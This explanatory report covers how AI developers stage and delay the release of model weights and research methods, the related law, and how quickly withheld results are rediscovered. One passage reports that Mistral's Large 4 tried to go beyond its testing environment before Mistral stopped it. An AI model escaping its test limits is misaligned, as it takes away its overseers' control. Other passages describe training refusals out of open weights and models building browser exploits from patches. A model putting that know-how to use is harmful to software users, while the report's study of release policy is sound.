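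| Hosted fine-tuning | Vetted defenders | Building tools that detect and block attacks |
| Direct study of the weights | Vetted safety researchers | Learning how safeguards fail and how capable the model is without them |
| Monitored use | The public | Seeing how people misuse the model |
| Published weights | Anyone | Independent use and modification |

Hosted fine-tuning, the least familiar of these stages, lets users bring their own data and training methods while the provider runs the training and keeps the weights on its servers. Users can make the model more dangerous this way than through ordinary requests, but the provider can monitor what they do and cut off their access. Thinking Machines wants to add this stage and has a financial interest in it, because it sells a hosted fine-tuning service called Tinker. Fine-tuning also has defensive uses. The winning team in a US government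 contest on automated cyber defence fine-tuned a model to find and repair flaws.

Monitored public access seems less informative to me than the proposal suggests.

Serious attackers have good reason to behave well on a monitored service and wait for the weights, so a period with little detected misuse would mostly show how careless or casual users behave.

Thinking Machines skipped some of these stages with Inkling, publishing the weights and opening hosted fine-tuning on the same day, 15 July. It held back the weights of a lighter model, Inkling-Small, until it had finished testing, and released them by the end of the month.

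The company tested both models for knowledge of weapons and hacking, compliance with harmful requests, and behaviour across text, images and sound. Four outside organisations had early access to Inkling: Scale AI tested for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for help with weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research for deception and sabotage. The company also fine-tuned the models to estimate the worst case. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

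Whether a model advances the frontier is a marginal test, and its baseline moves as other models improve. Thinking Machines accepts that not advancing the frontier is "important but not sufficient", and says it also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use. Outsiders cannot check much of this from the model card. It reports that Inkling scored 78 per cent on a safety test with adversarial requests, against 96 per cent for Claude Fable 5, but gives no scores for versions with refusals suppressed. Those scores would be more useful, because anyone who downloads the weights can make such a version.

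The proposal leaves the hardest decisions open. Thinking Machines acknowledges that it has not settled what evidence justifies moving to the next stage, how to treat uncertainty, what should halt progress or how to measure whether defenders are ready, and it has promised a more detailed framework. The proposal also names no outside body to make the decision, so for now the company that wants to release a model judges whether the world is ready for it. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* proposes that specialist bodies, such as the scientific advisers to the chemical weapons treaty organisation, work with government AI institutes on evaluations. These specialist bodies could at least help set the thresholds before a developer has a finished model it wants to publish.

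### Mistral's three weeks

Mistral opened a public preview of Large 4 on its servers on 6 October 2026, promised the weights by the end of the month, and published them on 29 October. The delay was partly staged disclosure for safety. ITPro reported that the weights would follow once security tests were complete. According to Cybernews' *Mistral Le Chonk AI model tests Europe’s AI ambitions*, security experts and government authorities were to test a version with fewer restrictions. That is the right version to test, because attackers can make a similar one from the weights.

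Mistral also waited because it had not finished training the model. Three more weeks of reinforcement learning raised its score on a test of coding in a terminal from 28 to 41 per cent. The released model was therefore noticeably more capable than the preview, and results from early October could not simply be assumed to apply to it. CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users* reports that testing with governments and companies helped improve the model's performance, which suggests that some of this testing was ordinary product testing.

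The release date also suggests that safety was not the main reason for the delay. Mistral announced the date before testing was finished and did not say what result would lead it to withhold the weights. Someone who finds a software vulnerability can commit to a publication date because the deadline pressures the maintainer to fix it, but no maintainer could make Large 4 safe by the end of October.

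Mistral reported that the final model refused 96.6 per cent of malicious cyber requests, the highest rate it had measured among open models. The preview had already refused about 95 per cent. Users can train the refusals away, and Pierre Stock, the company's vice president of science, acknowledged that once the model is out "it's impossible to contain access". He had also told Reuters that the model tried to go beyond its testing environment and that Mistral had prevented it. Anyone who runs the weights now has to handle such attempts themselves.

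### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Removing a model's refusals works because the model still has the knowledge they kept from users. Developers could instead filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that removing the refusals would expose less of that knowledge.

Experiments in 2025 gave mixed results. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some of them without documents related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text about such threats, and did so more than ten times better than models with safeguards added after training. The team saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

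Researchers at Anthropic found a smaller effect that year. Their filter reduced a model's accuracy on questions about dangerous weapons from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, removing about a third of its advantage over the 25 per cent expected from random guessing.

OpenAI got no clear benefit from a milder measure. It roughly halved the amount of several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which was trained without that reduction. This is not very surprising, since a model will probably still learn a fact that appears in 50 training documents instead of 100.

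In January 2026 Neil Rathi and Alec Radford reported in *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering* that removing individual tokens from training data works better than removing whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered models were about as weak on medical text as unfiltered models trained with 7,000 times less computing, and the effect grew with model size. Even their largest models were far smaller than Inkling, so it is uncertain whether the trend continues at that scale.

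Filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data cannot stop a user from supplying it later. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use such material when it appeared in a prompt or a search result, and browsing was one of the main reasons OpenAI's altered model did better in biology. Filtering should therefore work best for facts that are not on the open web, which is also where the proposed Biosecurity Data Levels would help most. It looks much less promising for cybersecurity, because repairing software takes most of the knowledge that an attacker needs.

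### The law on weights

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the first American export rule on model weights. It would have required a licence to send the weights of the most powerful models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, to most countries. The rule exempted published weights and closed models less powerful than the best open one. A company might therefore have needed a licence to send a model's weights to a single customer in Brazil, but not to publish them for anyone to download. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule.

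The exemption followed the older principle that export controls don't apply to published information, and officials also saw benefits in open models. In 2024, NTIA had advised against restricting them for the time being but recommended that the government monitor the risks. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and encouraged American companies to publish open models. In June 2026, the administration still used export controls against hosted models when it issued a directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive would have achieved little if Anthropic had already published the weights.

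The European Union regulates open models but does not require developers to release them in stages. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, among other duties. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the paperwork, unless the model poses "systemic risk". The law presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are open.

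news.at's *Mistral Large 4* notes that Mistral's documents do not give the model's classification. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active weight per token. Large 4 has about 52 billion active weights, so it would cross the threshold at roughly 32 trillion tokens, and some recent models have used more than that. Mistral may not qualify for the lighter rules anyway, because anyone offering Large 4 as a service needs a separate commercial licence.

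China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public in China, and exempt developers that offer no such service. A national plan from August 2025 promotes open-source AI. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models, so an American or European developer can usually point to one when arguing that its own release adds little.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) compared policy in the European Union, the United States, China and Britain, and found large differences in safety practice and no commonly adopted standard. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that the American government's risk review of AI models should include open weights. An American ban could apply to Hugging Face and the big cloud companies, which would keep a dangerous model from most ordinary businesses. It could not remove the model from servers abroad or delete copies that people already have,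 which is why the article calls for cooperation with China. A review would have to come before publication to do much good, and Congress or the courts would then face the First Amendment question that the encryption cases left open.

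## Withholding AI research methods

A rival that learned a model's training method could build another model, perhaps a better one, whereas the weights would give it only the finished model. A method is also harder to guard than a terabyte of weights, because the main idea may fit on a page and engineers take it with them when they change jobs. California, where much of the American AI industry is based, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Trade-secret law still applies to employees who leave, but their former employer would struggle to prove that they had reused an idea.

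### What goes into a method

The algorithm is usually the shortest part of an AI research method. In early 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a reinforcement learning algorithm called group relative policy optimization. The model attempts the same question several times, and a program marks each answer. Suppose two of eight answers are right and score 1, and the rest score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary, is about 0.43. Each answer's influence on training is its score minus the average, divided by the standard deviation. The right answers get about +1.7 each, so the model becomes more likely to produce similar ones, and the wrong answers get about −0.6 each. A common earlier method needed a second large model to judge how well the first was doing, which DeepSeek replaced with the average score.

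Other parts take longer to write down. A data recipe lists the sources of the training text, the filters that remove bad material, and the proportions and order of the rest. A reinforcement-learning environment consists of a task, a place to work on it, and an automatic check of the outcome. For example, the task may be to repair a broken program, with tests that pass once the model has fixed it. Developers also know which approaches failed, but they seldom publish this. An exception is DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on its R1 model, which briefly describes two failed approaches, including an attempt to train a separate model to grade each step of R1's reasoning.

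For a rival with good engineers and enough computing power, the data recipe and the training environments would probably save the most work, because knowing the general idea is not enough to reproduce them. They are also large enough that they can be protected in much the same way as weights. Algorithms leak most easily. A list of failures may also help a rival a great deal if it is about to repeat an expensive one.

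Researchers also need computing power to find and test new algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the race to superhuman AI, examined 36 innovations behind two open models. Some required training large models, so publishing those innovations saved other groups from having to do the same. But about half could have been developed with no more computing power than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. Secrecy is unlikely to stop others from finding these, because so many groups have enough computing power to test them.

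### How companies came to publish less

In its charter of April 2018, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its traditional publishing, and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3 still gave the model's size, its design and the proportions of its training data. In the GPT-4 report of March 2023, OpenAI left out all of these, along with the hardware, computing power and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was not yet as salient a reason as competition, though he expected that to change.

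Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's chatbots, in 2017. By 2025, its DeepMind laboratory was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, according to a Financial Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). Researchers often had to persuade several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. One told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." The report drew on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), so the six-month figure comes from their accounts, not a published policy.

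DeepSeek, by contrast, published many of its methods. In December 2024 it described the design of its V3 model, the amount of text used to train it and the computing time for the final run. A month later it published the training procedure for R1. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told an interviewer that closed technology gives only a temporary lead and that the company's real protection was its team. DeepSeek did keep its training data private, whereas the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, releases the data and training code for its OLMo models as well as the weights.

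### Safety or a head start

The condition a company sets for releasing its methods is a clue to why it withheld them, as with the atomic secrets of 1945, and so is what it publishes in the meantime. A company that fears misuse has a reason to publish its safety tests and defences quickly, while one protecting its lead has little.

DeepMind's reported six-month embargo looks mainly commercial. It lasts about as long as a product cycle, and nothing in the reports connects it to a defence or a safety test. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that, according to researchers, the laboratory held back work that showed Google's models performing worse than others, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Publishing the unfavourable comparisons would have embarrassed Google without helping anyone build a more dangerous model. The motive for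 withholding the work on OpenAI's models is less clear, since a paper on an unfixed weakness can help attackers.

A rule to publish safety research and withhold everything else gives no clear answer when a method is useful for both safety and capabilities. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", published in 2017 by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, described a way to train a system from people's judgements of which of two behaviours was better. The researchers saw it partly as safety research, because it could teach a system goals that nobody knew how to write down. The method later helped turn raw language models into commercial chatbots.

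### Norms for authors and conferences

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required authors to include a statement on their work's possible effects on society, including harmful ones. Supporters hoped authors would think about misuse before publishing and reviewers would learn to ask about it. The conference replaced the statement with a checklist the following year. ICML, another leading conference, has required impact statements since 2024 but lets authors who see nothing in particular to highlight use a stock sentence it provides.

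The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and campaign groups, published six recommendations in 2021. It wanted research leaders to consider harmful consequences early in a project and praise people who identified them, and conferences to review risky papers separately. NeurIPS has ethics reviewers examine papers that its other reviewers flag. But AI researchers commonly post their papers online before a conference has reviewed them, so even a strict committee can only keep a paper off the programme, which is much less power than Breit's committee had in 1940.

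Some recent proposals would restrict publication by law. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that it should be illegal to keep publishing research on more efficient and powerful AI techniques. Their colleagues at MIRI drafted an international agreement in November 2025 that would limit the scale of training and restrict some kinds of research. They reason that monitoring large data centres is enough only while dangerous models require them. Each published improvement lowers the computing power required, so governments would eventually have to monitor far more machines. Researchers have also begun to study enforcement, in work such as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026).

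*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) sets out the case against government restrictions on AI research. Regulators would have trouble knowing which ideas to restrict, researchers would have to register possible breakthroughs with the government, and officials could abuse the power. The paper accepts classification only for extremely narrow and dangerous subjects. The US government would also have to overcome NSDD-189 to restrict federally funded university research, and the First Amendment to restrict other research.

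Secrecy also concentrates power, because a few companies would keep using methods that universities and smaller firms could neither learn nor criticise. It hides mistakes as well. In 2020 OpenAI published a rule for using extra computing power that put most of it into a bigger model rather than more training data. DeepMind showed in 2022 that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate, and trained a model that outperformed another DeepMind model four times its size. In 2024 outside researchers found an error in part of DeepMind's analysis. Neither correction would have reached other laboratories if the companies had not published their work.

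Advocates of restriction could cite the same episode, since the correction made everyone's training more efficient. Whether that was good depends on how dangerous the next models are. A narrow rule seems easier to defend than a general ban. Under such a rule, a developer could delay publishing a method that sharply cuts the cost of developing a specific dangerous ability, and show it to outside reviewers in the meantime. Someone would still have to recognise such a method in advance, which Turner failed to do with plutonium.

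### 722 manuscripts from a private model

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had resolved more than 100 long-standing mathematical problems, but did not name the problems. OpenAI approached several mathematicians about an advisory board, but they set up an independent one instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members are unpaid, and AGMAI stresses that they have no power over any company's decisions.

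AGMAI asked mathematicians for their views and received more than 600 replies. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, published on 29 September 2026, asks AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot use. It asks companies that do so anyway to release significant results as soon as possible, with the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time and the cost. It also asks them to state how many comparable problems the model failed to solve.

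A week later OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on GitHub, in 372 families of related results. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it supplied summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families, an average computing cost and the number of problems attempted. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* notes that OpenAI did not release the prompts or the computing time for each problem, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that it did not name the model.

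| Claim | What OpenAI published | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem is true | For about 42 per cent of main results, a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step | The logic, by running the file; then whether the formal statement matches the one in the paper |
| A theorem is true | For the rest, a manuscript only | The argument, if a specialist has time to read it |
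| A result is new | Citations | Earlier literature |
| One agent usually solved the problem from one prompt | OpenAI's word and ten summaries | Very little without the model |
| The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking | An average | Very little without the model |

Anybody who understands a proof can check it, whoever or whatever produced it, so mathematics suits this kind of release better than most subjects. But Lean checks only the formal statement it receives. If a programmer accidentally defines an empty set, Lean will accept a proof that every member is prime. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found a related problem in OpenAI's September proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that the Lean code did not correspond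 to the written paper. Hansen thought the code did contain a solution, and OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts on 7 October because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit by OpenAI with finding the problem, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. OpenAI keeps earlier versions public, so readers can see what changed.

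OpenAI could have avoided some of this by publishing in stages. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought it should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). It had taken a similar approach in August, when it released ten results, all with complete Lean proofs, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) describes. In October, however, specialists had to sort through the whole collection. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, of which seven seemed relevant to him and one had a Lean proof.

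The withheld details matter most for judging the model. OpenAI posed it roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If each family of manuscripts answers one problem, OpenAI published results on about 9 per cent of them. That record might be impressive or modest, depending on which problems the model failed to solve. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wants OpenAI to publish those problems too. He also advises treating claims that one agent solved a problem in one attempt as unverified until other people can use the model.

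The prompts for a geometry problem seem to pose little danger, though they might show rivals how OpenAI gets the best results from its model. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* describes mathematics as an unusual form of marketing in OpenAI's rivalry with Anthropic. OpenAI could have a safety reason for keeping the model itself private. It says it is working to release the model responsibly but has given no date or condition.

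Later in October, OpenAI withheld a proof as well as the method used to produce it. It said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, is well-founded. Five physicists are keeping the 1,147-page proof private until they are convinced that it is correct. Checking before publication is sensible, but OpenAI has already claimed credit for a proof that other mathematicians cannot examine. It could have kept the proof private without announcing it, and published a hash commitment to establish the date.

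### What regulators may read

Companies can also give a regulator information that they keep from the public. Voluntary promises to publish have proved unreliable. At a 2024 summit hosted by Britain and South Korea, Google and other companies promised to report publicly on their models' abilities and risks. According to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but took three weeks to publish a six-page model card, the document that describes how developers built and tested a model.

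California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, and the EU's AI Act now require some reporting. California's strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. A voluntary EU code of practice explains how developers of the most capable models can meet their duties on risk.

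| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | No duty to report them | Design, training techniques, main design choices, data sources and computing power, for the EU's AI Office on request |
| Risk assessments | A public summary with each new model; regular confidential summaries on internal use | Under the code, a full report to the AI Office and a public summary where needed |
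| Serious incidents | To the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Without undue delay; under the code, a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| What stays from the public | Trade secrets and details that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Trade secrets and other confidential material that officials receive; under the code, details that would weaken safeguards |

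Of the two rules, only the EU's covers the methods themselves. An official could learn that a developer had found a much cheaper way to train a dangerous model, without the developer's rivals learning it too. But the AI Office needs specialists who can understand the documents, and its files become an attractive target for spies. Requesting documents only when there is a reason to reduces that risk, but the office may not know when to ask.

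*Position* (2025) argues that academics may lose the AI Act's research exemptions when they release a model or system alongside a paper, as AI conferences encourage them to do. A university group could then face more paperwork for releasing its model than for keeping it private.

Outside auditors see only what the developer chooses or is legally required to share. California makes large developers disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but does not require them to show those evaluators the training method. The state also requires a developer that redacts a published document to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret information, and to keep the unredacted version for five years.

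## How long a delay lasts and what it costs

Whoever holds a result can decide when to publish it, but not when somebody else will find, steal or print it. Past delays have lasted from three weeks to more than 66 years.

| What the holder withheld | Promised condition for release | How long the delay lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia's neutron papers, 1939 | Certainty that publication would do no harm | About a month | The French group published |
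| Halban and Kowarski's sealed papers, 1940 | "Until conditions allow" | More than 66 years | An anniversary |
| Letters on plutonium, 1941 | Publication eventually, with the original dates | About five years | The end of the war and a willing editor |
| American reactor technology, 1945 | Enforceable safeguards against military use | Mostly 10 to 14 years | Plans for a reactor industry |
| GCHQ's public-key method, 1973 | None | About four years | Independent rediscovery |
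| The hydrogen bomb article, 1979 | None | About six months | Another newspaper printed a letter on the design |
| H5N1 methods, 2011 | None for the public; access for approved readers | Four to six months | The advisory board reversed its advice |
| The largest GPT-2, 2019 | No fixed condition | Nine months | OpenAI's decision, after students had released a copy |
| Microsoft's ricin study, 2023 | Wide adoption of the repairs | About two years, or 14 months to the preprint | The repairs spread, and peer review finished |
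| The Dolby flaw, 2025 | 90 days, or 30 days after a fix | 111 days | The deadline policy |
| Google's quantum circuits, 2026 | None | Two months | Independent reconstruction |
| Mistral Large 4's weights, 2026 | The end of October | 23 days | The announced date |

Only the Dolby flaw and Mistral's weights had a release date that outsiders could check, and both came out on time. In five of the twelve cases, other people's work ended the delay or left much less to protect. The table probably understates how long secrets last, because it cannot include results that are still secret.

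### A simple model of rediscovery

The following model is only an illustration. Suppose that a holder plans an embargo of length T, and that rivals rediscover and publish the result at a constant rate r. With a constant rate, the chance of rediscovery next month is the same however long the secret has already lasted. The mean time to rediscovery is 1/r, and the chance that the secret survives to time t is e^(−rt). The delay ends at T or at rediscovery, whichever comes first. Adding up the chance of survival at every moment from 0 to T gives:

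expected delay = (1 − e^(−rT)) / r

| Mean time to rediscovery | 3-month embargo | 12-month embargo | 24-month embargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.6 months | 2.0 months | 2.0 months |
| 8 months | 2.5 months | 6.2 months | 7.6 months |
| 24 months | 2.8 months | 9.4 months | 15.2 months |

If rivals need two months on average, extending the embargo from one year to two adds less than four hours to the expected delay. If they need 24 months, it adds almost six months.

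More rivals mean a higher r. If one group would take 24 months on average, twelve independent groups would take two. News that the result exists also raises r, because it attracts new groups and gives existing ones a reason to persist. If an announcement tripled the rate, the mean would fall from 24 months to eight, and a 12-month embargo would gain 6.2 months instead of 9.4. If publicity brought in a hundred times as many people, as Gidney guessed it might, the mean would fall from 24 months to about a week. That is implausible, because most newcomers would need more than a week to learn the subject.

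The model fails in several ways. The rate jumps when somebody publishes a missing piece, as Google's team did with its paper on multiplication. Leaks and theft end secrets too, so r has to include them. Rivals who find the result may also keep it to themselves, as GCHQ did. The holder would then think the secret was safe while a foreign agency was using it.

### How often people find the same thing

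Scientists often make the same discovery independently. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries made independently by two or more people. Robert Merton, who later studied 264 such cases, argued that many more go unrecorded because scientists drop a project when they learn that a rival has finished it. These lists show that rediscovery is common, but its rate can't be calculated from them because they leave out discoveries made only once. They also count discoveries made years apart as simultaneous. Newton worked out calculus about ten years before Leibniz did, and ten years would be a very long embargo.

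Records of software flaws have more precise dates. The research organisation RAND studied a stockpile of flaws that their holders had kept secret between 2002 and 2016. CyberScoop reports that others had found 0.87 per cent of them after 90 days, 5.7 per cent after a year and 40 per cent after 14 years. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found much more rediscovery in widely used software, with a rate of 12.7 per cent overall and a range from 10.8 per cent for the Chrome browser to 21.9 per cent for Android. For Android, Lawfare's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* gives 19 per cent within 90 days, about 22 times RAND's figure for the same period.

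The two studies looked at different flaws and different searchers. Bug hunters compete for rewards in the same popular programs, often with similar tools, whereas RAND's stockpile contained flaws that somebody had chosen to keep. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) found that people rediscover severe flaws more often than others, so an average understates the risk for severe ones. RAND could also count only flaws that became public, but Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that critics of secrecy worry more about adversaries who find a flaw and tell nobody.

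A constant rate does not fit these records well. At 5.7 per cent a year, others would have found 56 per cent of RAND's flaws after 14 years, but they found 40 per cent. In the data of Herr and colleagues, more than 60 per cent of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the original disclosure. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) offers the explanation that testers find the easy flaws first, so their rate of discovery falls steeply but never quite reaches zero. A flaw that has stayed hidden for a year is therefore probably hard to find and likely to stay hidden longer than a new one.

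That reasoning fails when a better kind of tester arrives. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), OpenAI's model found 81 unknown flaws that Mozilla rated high severity, after several generations of AI models had searched the browser. Cheaper models can also repeat a restricted model's discoveries. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave three models three attempts each at six flaws linked to Claude Mythos. GPT-5.5 found three, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. GPT-5.5's 18 attempts cost about $61. An attacker would need more attempts, because the test covered only particular source files and a real program has thousands.

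People who use the same AI model tend to find the same flaws. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the non-profit Epoch AI, includes an October 2026 test of GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model turned Firefox fixes that users had not yet received into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A Russian news report, *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), adds that each attack took 12 to 48 hours to build. Every time, the model found what was apparently the same unpublished flaw for escaping the browser's sandbox, the barrier that separates web pages from the rest of the computer. Once a model can find a flaw this reliably, everyone who has the model can find it, so how long a delay lasts depends more on when people get the model than on how many rival groups there are.

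### What written instructions leave out

Laser builders, like bomb designers, rely on tacit knowledge. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of gas laser. None got one working from published papers alone, and those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one.

Where work needs such skill, an embargo on the paper gains less time than the model suggests. Suppose a reader would need 10 months of practice after publication, and a rival laboratory would take 12 months to reach the same result through its own experiments, learning the skill on the way. Publication would then speed up that rival by only 2 months, though it would still help readers who could never have made the discovery themselves.

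AI may reduce how much practice people need. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models now do better than experts with doctorates at writing laboratory procedures and answering questions about failed experiments. Such advice could replace some of the conversations that Collins's laboratories relied on. The finding does not show that a beginner with a chatbot could do the experiment, because someone with good advice can still handle the equipment badly.

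### How far open models trail

Restricting access to a hosted model's abilities protects people only until an open-weight model has the same abilities. The lag between the two models is therefore a rough guide to how long that protection can last.

Using an index that combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured only cyber abilities and found that two leading Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, lagged by four to seven months.

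AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as analysing a compiled program, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. AISI also ran the models in simulated networks. In one, they attempted a 32-step attack on a company with about 20 computers, which AISI estimates would take an expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so this test is useful for comparing models but not for predicting how they would do against a well-protected company. In 2025 AISI measured a wider gap of six to ten months.

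Estimates disagree on whether open models lag further behind closed ones in cybersecurity than in general. In October, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on its cyber index, a longer lag than on its general index. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that the cyber index combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit-writing. But CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, found a shorter lag on cyber tasks. It judged GLM-5.2, released in June, similar to a closed model from December overall, a lag of six months, and to one from February on cyber tasks, a lag of four. The choice of tests seems to matter as much as the field. *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would raise Epoch's general estimate from four months to nearly eight.

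All these figures compare an open model with an older closed one that it has already matched, so they do not show when open models will match today's best. For example, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another general index, level with a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, while Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60. AISI likewise warns that its results do not predict when open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview made in April. Adding four to seven months to April would give August to November, but a large jump could take longer to repeat.

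Developers can also shorten or lengthen the lag between closed and open models. Offering the public hosted access to a closed model may help open-model companies catch up, because they can train on its answers. Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

### When publication helps defenders more

A delay is worthwhile only if earlier publication would have helped attackers more than defenders. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists factors to consider. Attackers gain little if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway or cannot use it. They gain most when they are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it, which the paper calls a "Goldilocks zone". Defenders gain most if they did not already know about the problem, if many people will work on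 a solution, and if an effective solution exists and can spread easily.

The form of publication determines whom it helps. A new insight helps experts who had not quite reached it, computer code helps people with less skill, and model weights help people who cannot afford to train the model themselves.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject the popular argument for publishing that somebody else soon will. They want researchers to ask which decision the whole field should make. That is a good rule for a conference or a funding body, which can influence many laboratories. A single laboratory with no influence over its rivals has to consider their likely behaviour, because it would bear all the disadvantages of silence and might delay the information's release by only two months.

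Shevlane and Dafoe thought that disclosing software flaws often helps defenders more than attackers. Vendors can usually write a patch within weeks, automatic updates spread it, and attackers would probably find many of the flaws themselves. This argument is weaker now that AI models can quickly build exploits from patches. It still holds where nearly all users get the update before the fix becomes visible.

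In biology, whether publication helps defenders more than attackers varies from case to case. There is still no vaccine for HIV, and publishing a way to make a virus that nobody can vaccinate against would mainly help attackers. The gap that Microsoft found in DNA screening was closer to a software flaw, because a few dozen companies could install the fix for everyone. The H5N1 mutations were a harder case, since knowing them helped laboratories watch for a dangerous strain but did not provide a treatment.

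For AI, the paper tentatively concludes that publication does more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases. Many misuses of AI exploit social habits, which nobody can patch. Criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive over the phone, and people cannot easily stop trusting familiar voices. Detection software helps less than it seems to, because a forger with a copy of the detector could discard everything it caught. The University of Washington team behind Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, found that the articles that got past its detector were harder to detect afterwards.

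The 2020 paper's reasoning leads to a different answer for a model that finds software flaws, because maintainers can patch those flaws. Maintainers should get such a model early, even if the public does not. Researchers should therefore consider what an AI system could attack and whether anyone can repair the target, rather than apply one rule to all of AI. Shevlane and Dafoe also consider only security, so a paper that does slightly more harm than good by their test might still be worth publishing for its scientific or economic value.

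### The time a defence takes

A short delay is most valuable when defenders can deploy a fix quickly. Suppose the holder tells defenders about a weakness at once and publishes two months later. If the defence takes 36 months to deploy, as replacing vulnerable cryptography might, the delay would reduce the period in which attackers can exploit the weakness from 36 months to 34. A browser update that takes two weeks to reach users would be in place before publication.

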